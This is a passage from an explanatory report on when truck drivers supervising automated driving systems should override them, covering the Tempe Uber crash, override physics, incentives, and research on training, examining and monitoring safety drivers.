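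A truck driver should act on far weaker suspicion, because a crash is much more than one and a half times as bad as a needless override. The researchers estimated a 24% chance of misplaced trust and a 15% chance of needless distrust in one scenario where the car succeeded 70% of the time. Those estimates assume that people could not tell a failing attempt from a successful one, but good supervisors learn to tell them apart.

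### What a second of waiting costs

The rule assumes that the driver decides once and that an override always works. In practice the driver can wait for more information, but waiting uses up the time budget and makes a successful override less likely. If an override prevents the harm in only a share s of the cases that need it, the threshold becomes

Cf/(Cf + s × Cm)

When s falls to one half, the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%, and the 8% cue no longer justifies the same override.

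The next table covers twelve occasions when the first driver sees the cue, one of which is a real failure. It assumes that in nine-tenths of the normal cases, the truck visibly responds within a second, which reassures the driver.

| What the driver does | Share of needed overrides that work | Needless overrides | Failures not prevented | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | – | 0 | 1 | 100 |
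| Overrides at once | 95% | 11 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Waits a second, with time to spare | 80% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 25.5 |
| Waits a second, with little time left | 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 75.5 |

With these figures, waiting is the better choice as long as the later override still works at least 46% of the time. At 29 m/s with an obstacle seven seconds ahead, a one-second wait leaves enough time to brake on the dry road assumed earlier, but on the wet road it uses up nearly all of the 1.2 seconds the driver has before braking must start.

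The driver can use that second to take hold of the wheel, move a foot over the brake and check the mirrors. These preparations do almost no harm if the truck then handles the situation itself. Choosing a deadline in advance also helps, such as "if we're not slowing by that sign, I brake", because a driver who keeps waiting for one more clue can be left with too little distance to stop.

### The Tempe crash

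The best-documented override that came too late involved a passenger car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 with one safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

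| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The system predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
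| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

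The one-second delay came from the same trade-off a driver faces. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so they had the system suppress emergency braking for a second while it checked the hazard. If the car could still avoid the crash after that by braking at up to 7 m/s², it would do so. If not, it would only slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The design relied on the operator to act during the delay, but gave her no signal when it began.

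The Uber operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

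An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian 74 metres ahead and entering the next lane. The investigators calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. That seems cautious, because at 44 mph and the 0.92 g of braking that police measured, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which leaves 2.7 seconds to start braking. A truck at the same speed would have had 1.6 seconds on the dry road assumed earlier. On the wet road it would have needed 77 metres, so it could not have stopped in time even if the operator had braked immediately.

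An operator who was watching could still have misread the car. It was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, and an operator hoping it had noticed the pedestrian might have taken this as a sign that it had. But it was slowing far too gently for a person in the road, and a supervisor has to recognise this kind of difference.

Even late braking might have saved the pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and found that this system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 cases, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

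Uber later removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a needless stop does less harm than on a motorway.

The crash is an extreme case, but other drivers have also looked away at the wrong moment. In June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California. According to Digital Trends, its driver said he had been on his phone with the car in "self-drive" mode, though police did not confirm which system, if any, was on.

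### How an override can make things worse

Stopping a car quickly in its lane is fairly simple, but a truck's weight, height and trailer can make a sudden override dangerous.

The first danger is to the traffic behind. Suppose the driver of a following car takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. If the truck brakes at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres in that time and the car is closing at 27 km/h. If the truck slows at 1.5 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by 1.7 metres and the car is closing at 8 km/h.

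An articulated truck can also fold at the joint between tractor and trailer. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering have to share:

√(braking² + sideways²) ≤ grip

On a slippery road where the tyres can provide 4 m/s² in total, braking at 3.5 m/s² leaves only 1.9 m/s² for turning. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, they can barely resist a sideways push. The trailer, still moving forwards, can then push the back of the tractor round until the two fold together (jackknifing). If the trailer's wheels lock instead, the trailer may swing out into the next lane.

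Anti-lock brakes make jackknifing less likely by easing off the brake on a wheel that is about to lock. They cannot create grip, so a driver who brakes fully and swerves on ice may still lose control. An engine brake slows only the tractor's driven wheels, so strong engine braking can start a jackknife on a slippery road even if the driver never touches the brake pedal.

Swerving brings the risk of a rollover. To move sideways by a distance y in T seconds, a truck has to accelerate to one side for half the time and to the other side for the rest. The sideways acceleration is at least

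a = 4y/T²

For a 3.66-metre lane, the formula gives a peak lateral acceleration of 0.9 m/s² for a four-second lane change, 1.6 m/s² for three seconds and 3.7 m/s² for two. The true peak is higher because nobody can reverse the steering instantly. A two-second lane change could therefore overturn the truck with the tall load described earlier, which tips at 3.9 m/s² or less.

Steering back after a swerve can be more dangerous than the swerve itself. The trailer follows the tractor with a delay, so a driver who straightens up in the new lane may do so while the trailer is still leaning from the swerve. With two trailers, the rear one can swing harder than the tractor, and the driver may feel nothing alarming until that trailer tips.

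Steering interventions are easier to misjudge at high speed. Sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed, so the same turn of the wheel produces roughly nine times as much at 90 km/h as at 30 km/h. A driver who steers mostly in depots and leaves the motorway to the system practises wheel movements much larger than are safe in a motorway swerve.

A rushed driver may also focus on the wrong problem. A 2018 column in Heavy Duty Trucking compared sudden takeovers to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The pilots made baffling errors after a faulty airspeed sensor caused the autopilot to switch off, possibly because the abrupt change from calm to alarm narrowed their attention. The comparison is suggestive at best, since flying a stalled airliner has little in common with steering a truck.

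The driver needs to be surer of a failure before making a harsh override, because it does more harm when it is needless. With the harm of a missed failure still set at 100, suppose that easing off the accelerator does 1 unit of harm when needless and prevents only half the crashes when the truck is failing. Easing off is then worth doing when the chance of failure is above 2%. A needless swerve with a tall load might do 40 units of harm, so even if swerving always prevented the crash, the threshold would be 29%. In the very reliable truck, the cue meant a 4.3% chance of failure, which was too low to justify firm braking but is high enough to justify easing off. Starting gently also makes it less likely that the driver will need to brake hard later.

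Developers have to consider whether a person can recover the truck at all. Aurora says in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that its safety cases for trucks with an operator at the wheel cover how controllable the vehicle is and how the company hires and trains operators.

### Judging how well a takeover went

A fast takeover can be a bad one, so researchers also measure what the vehicle does afterwards. Common measures include the hardest braking, the greatest sideways acceleration, how far the vehicle strays from its lane and the shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, so a truck 30 metres behind a car and closing at 10 m/s is three seconds from collision.

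In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 people in a car simulator take over on a motorway seven seconds before reaching a crash scene, then change lanes to pass the crash. They varied the traffic and the memory task that occupied the drivers beforehand. They analysed 466 takeovers using the drivers' reaction times, the paths they steered and their own ratings of the risk, the time available and their performance.

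In a simulator experiment, drivers who were more aware of the situation reacted faster, especially in their first reflexes. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded what the situation demanded. If that holds for trucks, a driver with a heavy trailer in dense traffic could react promptly and still steer badly, because they would have little spare capacity. But the simulated car had no trailer. The experiment also did not test whether drivers could recognise a failure themselves, because every takeover came with a request.

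The researchers also cite earlier work in which drivers' opinions of their own takeovers did not match the paths they had driven. This mismatch could be worse in a truck, where the driver may not notice that the trailer crossed a lane marking. The researchers warn that a driver who brakes hard to take over quickly puts pressure on the vehicles behind. A fair assessment of a truck takeover would therefore measure the time to collision both ahead of and behind the truck, and record the path of the trailer's rear wheels.

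### What would have happened without the override?

Drivers who override the software rarely learn whether they needed to. For example, a driver may brake because a car in the next lane is drifting toward the truck. If the car then stays in its lane, the driver may feel that braking was wise, but the software might have braked a moment later, or there might have been no need to brake at all.

Crash records provide only partial evidence about when truck drivers should override. Espeland (2026) analysed 1,493 US crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. In each, an automated driving system had been on within the 30 seconds before the crash. Only 37 of the crashes involved heavy vehicles, and the detailed breakdown covers only light vehicles.

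In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle struck the other in 8 of 24 cases where its safety driver had deliberately switched the system off beforehand, and in 1 of 30 where a safety driver was aboard and the system was still on. This difference is weak evidence that overriding is dangerous, because drivers switch the system off when they see trouble coming, so the first group probably contains more situations that were already going wrong. The records also omit overrides that prevented a crash. Espeland makes no safety claims from these counts.

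The details of a crash may not settle whether the override was a mistake. In an earlier incident, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of an Uber test car, and the test car's operator steered away and hit a parked car. That may have been much better than a head-on collision.

Engineers can investigate an override by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator without it. Volvo did something similar for the Tempe crash, adding its own braking system to the simulation. Engineers have to guess how other people would have behaved, and their guesses get worse the further the replay departs from the recorded events. A replay is most convincing when the truck would have hit something within a second or two. None of the truck trials and crashes described here comes with such a replay, though developers have the recordings to make one.

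Driving without overrides gives more direct evidence of what the software can do. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* reports Aurora's claim that its trucks had driven 250,000 miles autonomously by January 2026 without a collision that the company attributed to its system. As with the lane closures, a clean record does not rule out rare failures. A system that averaged one collision every 83,000 miles would still have about a 5% chance of driving 250,000 miles without causing one.

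### When companies count overrides

In the first example, a driver who decides perfectly makes eleven needless overrides for every useful one. A manager who counted only the needless ones would conclude that 92% of this driver's overrides were wrong.

Penalties for needless overrides should make drivers hold back. If the company's disapproval raises the driver's loss from a needless override from 5 to 25, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, well above the 8% cue. Praise for making few overrides can have the same effect because it discourages necessary ones too. If every override takes 5 from the driver's bonus or reputation, the threshold becomes (5 + 5)/105, or 9.5%, which is still high enough for the driver to ignore the cue.

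Drivers may also face the opposite pressure, to override, because they could die in a crash and have seen companies blame the person in the cab, as TuSimple did. A driver who fears blame for crashes more than complaints about needless overrides will take over early and often. We don't know which pressure is stronger. Ding and colleagues kept the points the same throughout their experiment, so it can't show whether changing the incentives would change people's decisions.

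Uber's instructions to its operators set the threshold for intervening too high. Operators were supposed to step in only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had made an error or misclassified something. In the Tempe crash, the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. An operator who waited to be that certain would have acted too late to stop.

The instruction doesn't explain the Tempe crash, though, because the operator was looking at her phone. Uber gave her a performance award in late 2017, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not for few overrides. The company seems to have expected some cautious overrides, because after each takeover the car's display showed one button for a hazardous situation and another for odd behaviour by the system.

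Drivers can feel pressure from public performance figures even if nobody intends it. FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane* reports about 92% "autonomous coverage" on a freight route between Temple and Laredo, with safety drivers aboard. Every stretch of manual driving lowers that percentage, whether or not the driver had good reason to take over. The figure helps show how much of the route the system can handle, but making it a target for drivers would reward them for leaving the system on when they doubt it.

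A driver who makes few needless overrides may understand the truck well or may wait too long to intervene. To tell which, a company also has to look for late or missed overrides. It should judge each decision by what the driver could see at the time, because a replay may show plans the truck made that the driver couldn't see from the cab.

The strictest rule is never to override. In May 2025, Aurora moved an observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's maker. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that this person could intervene if needed. Aurora later told Heavy Duty Trucking that its observers "do not interact with or have any influence over the truck" while it hauls commercial loads.

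Both statements can be true if the observer has working controls and orders to leave them alone. Such orders make sense if the truck fails so rarely that an observer's doubts are nearly always mistaken, but they would be hard to follow if the truck were plainly steering at a barrier. Aurora also told Overdrive that observers don't have to follow the legal limits on driving time, since the system does all the driving. An observer could be more tired than a driver who keeps to those limits, which is another reason not to rely on observers to catch errors.

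## Training, testing and monitoring drivers

A company that relies on a driver to intervene has to teach the driver to recognise a failure and correct it without causing a worse one. Safety drivers get the most training for this, at least officially. The driver of an assisted truck also has to catch errors that the system misses, but may have only a manual to learn from.

### What safety drivers learn

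The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) describes a full training programme, from hiring to refresher courses. The consortium is an industry body under SAE, and its advice is voluntary. It wrote the document to complement J3018, SAE's own guidance on testing prototypes on public roads, which SAE revised in 2020.

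Candidates need at least three years' driving experience, a licence for the class of vehicle and no serious traffic offences in the past three years. They also have to pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal record check. In interviews, the company should look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. Maintaining that expectation may be harder than finding people who have it, because each week without a failure makes one seem less likely.

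Training starts without any automation. On a closed course, trainees practise stopping, swerving and regaining control after a swerve. They then drive by hand on the kinds of road where the company tests, and take a written and practical exam. They study the automated system only after passing. They learn the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor, the system's limits, and how to tell whether it is on. They practise with it on a closed track, where some exercises include staged failures, and then take another exam.

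Nobody should supervise a truck on public roads before passing both exams. Even after passing, a trainee may first ride along to watch how a working crew communicates, then drive under supervision in gradually harder traffic.

Safety drivers also have to be retested, both on their driving and on the current hardware and software. Refresher training should repeat the swerves and staged failures on the closed track, because drivers seldom use those skills on the road. The crew should get a briefing at least once a day on software changes, known limits, the route and the weather.

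The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, whereas Chinese law requires 20 minutes after four hours. It admits that no definitive research supports any particular shift limit for safety drivers. It also points out that as a system improves, its safety drivers have to stay vigilant for longer between failures.

Torc had four grades of safety driver in 2021. The lowest could only move trucks with the automated system powered off. The next could drive by hand while the system collected data, and the third could supervise the system on a closed course. Only the top grade could supervise it on public roads. Whenever the system was driving, a second trained person, the "safety conductor", ran the test, watched the safety driver's performance and could stop the test.

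Embark, another developer of self-driving trucks, described a similar course in 2018, a few months after the Tempe crash. According to FreightWaves' *Embark CEO*, its drivers averaged more than a million miles of professional experience. They studied in a classroom, practised on a test track with staged faults, trained in the trucks and took a final exam like a driving test. Embark also limited them to fewer driving hours than federal law allowed.

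Torc and Embark were describing their own training, and a demanding course does not prove that the people who pass it catch more errors.

### Practising failures on a closed track

Suppose a trainee is supervising a truck on a closed track at 80 km/h. An instructor sends a command that points the truck half a degree to the right of its lane. No alarm sounds. The trainee has about 2.7 seconds to notice the drift, take the wheel and steer back gently before the front corner reaches the lane marking. Engineers call this exercise fault injection, because the instructor deliberately introduces an error into a working system.

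Drivers can read in a manual that the truck may drift where the lane lines are faded, but they need practice to learn how slight the drift looks from the cab at first, how the wheel feels when they take over from the system, and how the trailer responds a moment later. On a test track, a trainee who waits too long crosses a painted line with nothing beyond it to hit, and can safely learn how soon to take over.

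Fault injection also lets drivers see rare errors more often. At the rate assumed earlier, one error every 100 hours, a driver would need about 100 working days to see ten errors, while an instructor could stage ten in a morning.

The consortium recommends starting training with scripted encounters that the instructors know the system can handle. Trainees then face situations beyond its abilities, and finally supervise it while it runs in a degraded state. This order makes sense because a driver who has never seen the truck brake late for a car and stop safely may treat every late stop as a failure.

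The main weakness of track training is that drivers expect something to go wrong. A driver who catches every fault in a one-hour session may still miss one in the seventh hour of an ordinary shift. Instructors can reduce this problem by staging faults at random after long uneventful stretches. They should also stage odd but safe behaviour by the truck, or trainees will learn to override it whenever it surprises them.

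Instructors also cannot stage faults that nobody has thought of. The designers of the Tempe car had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so they would have been unlikely to include such a crossing in a training session.

The consortium says that companies should never inject faults on public roads to train drivers. It allows simulators for the most dangerous cases, but warns that they can't fully reproduce the feel of driving. None of the training experiments described here tested fault injection, so the case for it is based on reasoning and developers' experience.

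### What the driver of an assisted truck gets

The consortium's advice does not apply to Level 2. A fleet may run its own training course or let drivers start without a briefing.

Surveys show that when nobody requires training, many car owners learn to use assisted driving systems by trial and error. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these surveys. In one, more than three-quarters of participants had received some instruction at the dealership, but fewer than 17% said it was formal. In another, fewer than half of owners had consulted the manual about their system.

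Drivers learn best by trial and error when mistakes are frequent and harmless. In road tests published in 2020, the American motoring organisation AAA tried five cars with assisted driving and recorded a problem about every 8 miles. Nearly three-quarters of the problems involved lane keeping, according to *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025). The owner of such a car will soon learn that it wanders in its lane, but may never find out how it responds to a lorry stopped ahead. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a study in which car drivers who had used a system for six months understood it less well than people who had received brief formal instruction.

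A fleet can train drivers more easily than a car maker can, because it can make training part of the working day. An owner-driver who buys an assisted truck is in much the same position as a car owner.

The law does little to close the gap. In the United States, people seeking their first licence for a heavy truck must complete entry-level training, but the federal curriculum mainly covers driving by hand. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to train their test drivers. China's 2021 national rules for road tests also require the testing organisation to train the person at the wheel, including in how to handle emergencies.

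The European Union has the most extensive training requirements for ordinary truck drivers. Professional drivers there must complete 35 hours of further training every five years. The official syllabus lists driver assistance and automation devices among many other topics, so a driver could meet the requirement without practising a takeover.

### Does training change what drivers do?

The best training result comes from a short computer course for car drivers. In *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi and Roberts (2020) divided 36 people into three groups. One took the course, another read material from a user manual, and the third learned about unrelated features.

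The course showed 14 driving scenes, and trainees clicked a button when they thought they should take control from an assisted driving system. Seven scenes contained something beyond the system's limits, such as a sharp bend, missing lane lines or roadworks. The other seven were harmless, so nobody could succeed by clicking every time. After a mistake, the program explained the problem, let trainees try again and later gave them a harder version.

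All three groups then drove ten scenes in a simulator, seven of which required a takeover. Drivers who had taken the course regained control more effectively and were more aware of the situation than drivers in the other groups. However, the test used much the same kinds of hazard as the course, so it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a limit they had not practised.

Zhang and colleagues got a less encouraging result from two experiments with 60 car drivers each. In one, all the drivers learned what the systems did, how to switch them on and off, and where they were unreliable. Some also answered questions and got feedback, while others had extra lessons on distraction and on trusting the system too much. In the other, drivers learned from a video or in a real car, and either watched a demonstration or practised.

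Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge. Feedback helped the most in the first experiment, and training in a car helped more than a video in the second. But when drivers faced simulated situations that the systems could not handle reliably, no kind of training significantly improved their decisions about switching the systems off.

Everyone in both experiments received some training, so that result does not show that training is useless. The groups were also small enough that the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers saw hints that training in a car improved decisions mainly in situations like the ones drivers had practised. If so, the two studies may not conflict, because Ebadi and Roberts trained people to make the same decision they later tested, and general lessons about a system may not train that decision.

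### Feeling familiar without knowing more

A US project tried to establish what drivers should be taught in the first place. Manser, Noble and colleagues (2019), in *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology*, recommend five topics:

- the purpose of the systems, with their risks and benefits
- the levels of automation and the driver's responsibility at each one
- changing between assisted and manual driving, and handling malfunctions
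- the main components, such as cameras and radar, and where they are
- the limits of each system.

The list suits truck drivers too, but they would also need to know how the load and trailer affect an override. The project's experiments suggest that covering these topics once is not enough.

In a driving simulator, 30 people aged 55 or over either watched a video about an assisted driving system, received a demonstration from an instructor or got no training. The researchers then measured how closely the drivers followed another car while steering and controlling speed themselves. Neither kind of training produced a safety benefit. Untrained women left the longest gap in the first drive, an average of 8.8 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for trained women. With only five women in each group, one or two very cautious drivers could account for much of that difference.

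Training may have helped drivers spend less time looking at the touchscreen that controlled the system. Untrained men looked at it about 35% of the time, compared with 9% after the video and 14% after the demonstration. These groups were just as small, and the follow-up tests comparing the types of training were not statistically significant.

In the other experiment, 40 people learned about a Tesla Model S from its manual or from an interactive lesson in the parked car, then drove it on a test track. Only four could identify every listed situation in which the cruise control might not work as expected immediately after training, and only two could after the drive. For lane keeping, only one person identified every situation each time. Missing a single situation counted as a wrong answer, so many participants may have known most of the limits.

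Participants' confidence changed much more than their knowledge. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their familiarity with vehicle automation at an average of 3.4 before training, 3.5 after it and 5.0 after the drive. After six laps at no more than 35 mph, they felt more familiar with the car but knew no more about its limits. If a fleet asks new drivers whether they feel comfortable with a truck, some could therefore say yes without knowing when its automation will fail.

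Manser and colleagues conclude that any training is better than none for trust and performance. Their simulator experiment does not support this for performance, and their test-track experiment could not test the conclusion because all its participants were trained. Their suggestion that companies spread training over time is more convincing, because most people still had gaps in their understanding after one lesson and a short drive.

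### Will drivers use the training?

Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether car drivers would take training without being told to. They asked 61 people to drive a car, described as an electric prototype, on a 107-mile trip and to use its assisted driving system. The participants had little or no experience with such systems and did not know the study was about training.

A short printed guide lay on the passenger seat. About half the participants could also watch a video of about three minutes while the car was parked. The others could instead listen to six short messages, lasting about three minutes in total, which the car offered during the drive on straight stretches away from merging traffic.

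| Training | People who could use it | People who said they did |
|---|---|---|
| Messages during the drive | 31 | 27 (87%) |
| Video in the parked car | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| Printed guide | 61 | 34 (56%) |

Camera recordings showed that 23 of the 31 people offered the messages played all six. Across both groups, seven people said they had used no training, although they were about to drive an unfamiliar car with an unfamiliar system. Drivers with no researchers waiting for them to return would probably use less training.

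On the outward half of the trip, people offered the messages had the system switched on 74% of the time, compared with 55% for those offered the video. This difference in use does not show that they supervised the system better, and the study did not test whether the training made anyone safer.

The messages are promising for trucks because they can reach the driver at a chosen place. Shortly before known roadworks, for example, a message could remind the driver that the truck may follow the old lane lines. It would have to be brief, because a driver listening to a lesson may pay less attention to the road.

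### The missing truck experiments

All these experiments used cars or car simulators. FMCSA has planned two truck-simulator studies with professional drivers. One would involve about 100 drivers and cover Level 2, Level 3 and training to reduce distraction. The other would involve about 80 and examine how a person and an automated truck work as a team, which is relevant to whether the system can share the work of a long trip.

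Studies of this size could show whether professional drivers learn differently from the car drivers in earlier experiments. But to test how well drivers supervise, the studies would need to include some failures without a takeover request, because drivers who are alerted to every failure can do well by waiting for the alarm.

### How to examine a driver

Driving examiners need to know what good supervision looks like. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight Dutch driving assessors, who normally train examiners, this question. Each assessor sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car, watching a live view of the road, while a hidden driver drove through real traffic jams. The assessors thought aloud as they operated what appeared to be a Level 3 system.

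The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took control 43 times without being asked. They did so in some cases to stop the car from holding up traffic. When a request came for no visible reason, they searched for its cause. They kept checking the mirrors even though the system allowed them to look away. One assessor said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him.

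The researchers propose testing whether a candidate checks all round the vehicle after a takeover request, looks for the reason for the request, takes over voluntarily when the system disrupts traffic, and confirms which mode is active after each change.

The researchers want the candidate to check all round before using any control, which is sensible before changing lanes. But with seven seconds' warning of an obstacle on a wet road, the truck driver in the earlier example had only 1.2 seconds to start braking, and checking both mirrors could take that long. Examiners should give credit for braking first in that case, and for checking first when there is time.

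Whether a voluntary takeover is good driving also depends on the driver's job. A Level 3 driver may be right to take over to keep traffic moving, but a safety driver who did so would spoil the test of the automated system.

The assessors may also have set a standard that Level 3 does not require. An exam that penalises candidates for looking away penalises them for using the system as its makers intended. Bazilinskyy and colleagues respond that people should prove they can supervise actively before earning permission to use a system that lets them stop supervising. They compare this with pilots, who must master manual flight before learning to manage advanced autopilots.

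Eight assessors are enough to suggest what an exam could cover, but too few to set a pass mark. They took control by pressing two buttons, so the experiment could not test their steering or braking. A language model identified the themes in their comments, though other models produced broadly similar ones.

A Dutch driving exam lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether someone can stay attentive for hours. Truck fleet operators could instead test drivers late in a shift, on a closed track, by triggering a fault without warning.

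### What cameras and steering sensors can detect

Between exams, companies can monitor drivers electronically. A camera facing the driver estimates where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are closing. A sensor in the steering system detects the small force of a hand on the wheel, or a sensor in the rim detects touch. The consortium recommends some form of monitoring for all safety drivers, with either immediate warnings or regular reviews of the recordings.

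Monitoring systems are good at detecting visible inattention. A working gaze camera should easily detect repeated glances at a phone, like those of the operator in the Tempe crash. The systems are much worse at detecting what a driver thinks, as the next table shows.

| What the driver is doing | Gaze camera | Steering-wheel sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a phone | Usually detects it | Detects it only if the hands leave the wheel |
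| Falling asleep | Often detects closing eyes | May notice only when the grip loosens |
| Staring ahead while thinking about something else | Often misses it | Misses it |
| Watching a stopped van and expecting the truck to brake | Misses it | Misses it |
| Steering by hand and wrongly believing that speed control is off | Misses it | Misses it |

Some of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track had been staring at the road ahead, so a camera that only checked for open, forward-facing eyes would have rated them as attentive.

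Monitoring can also discourage good habits. A truck driver has to look away from the road ahead to check the mirrors, especially before an override that might involve changing lanes. If the system treats every long mirror check as distraction, the driver may learn to check less. The system therefore has to distinguish a look at the mirror from a look at a phone, which can be difficult when the driver's head barely moves.

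*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK evidence review of Level 2 systems, recommends training drivers better and monitoring them using physiological data. Such measurements might reveal sleepiness earlier, but a heart sensor cannot show whether the driver knows that the truck ignores stationary objects.

The truck's response after it detects inattention is just as important. Embark's trucks sounded and displayed warnings for five seconds, then handed control back to the driver, according to FreightWaves. At 29 m/s, a truck covers 145 metres in that time. If the driver still hasn't responded, the truck is handing control to someone it has just detected as distracted. The car that Greatbatch and colleagues used also switched off its assistance if the driver ignored reminders to hold the wheel, but it turned on the hazard lights and slowed to a crawl. Slowing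 down in a live lane is dangerous too, though probably less so than continuing at motorway speed with nobody steering.

Monitoring records are more useful when someone reviews them with the driver. Embark checked its footage at random and after specific events. A reviewer could pause a recording before a lane closure and ask the driver what the truck was about to do. A wrong answer would reveal a mistaken belief even if the driver's eyes and hands had been in the right place. Drivers could also answer such questions aloud during a training run. Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that thinking aloud may make people more analytical than usual, so a driver who answers well may not pay the same attention on an ordinary shift.
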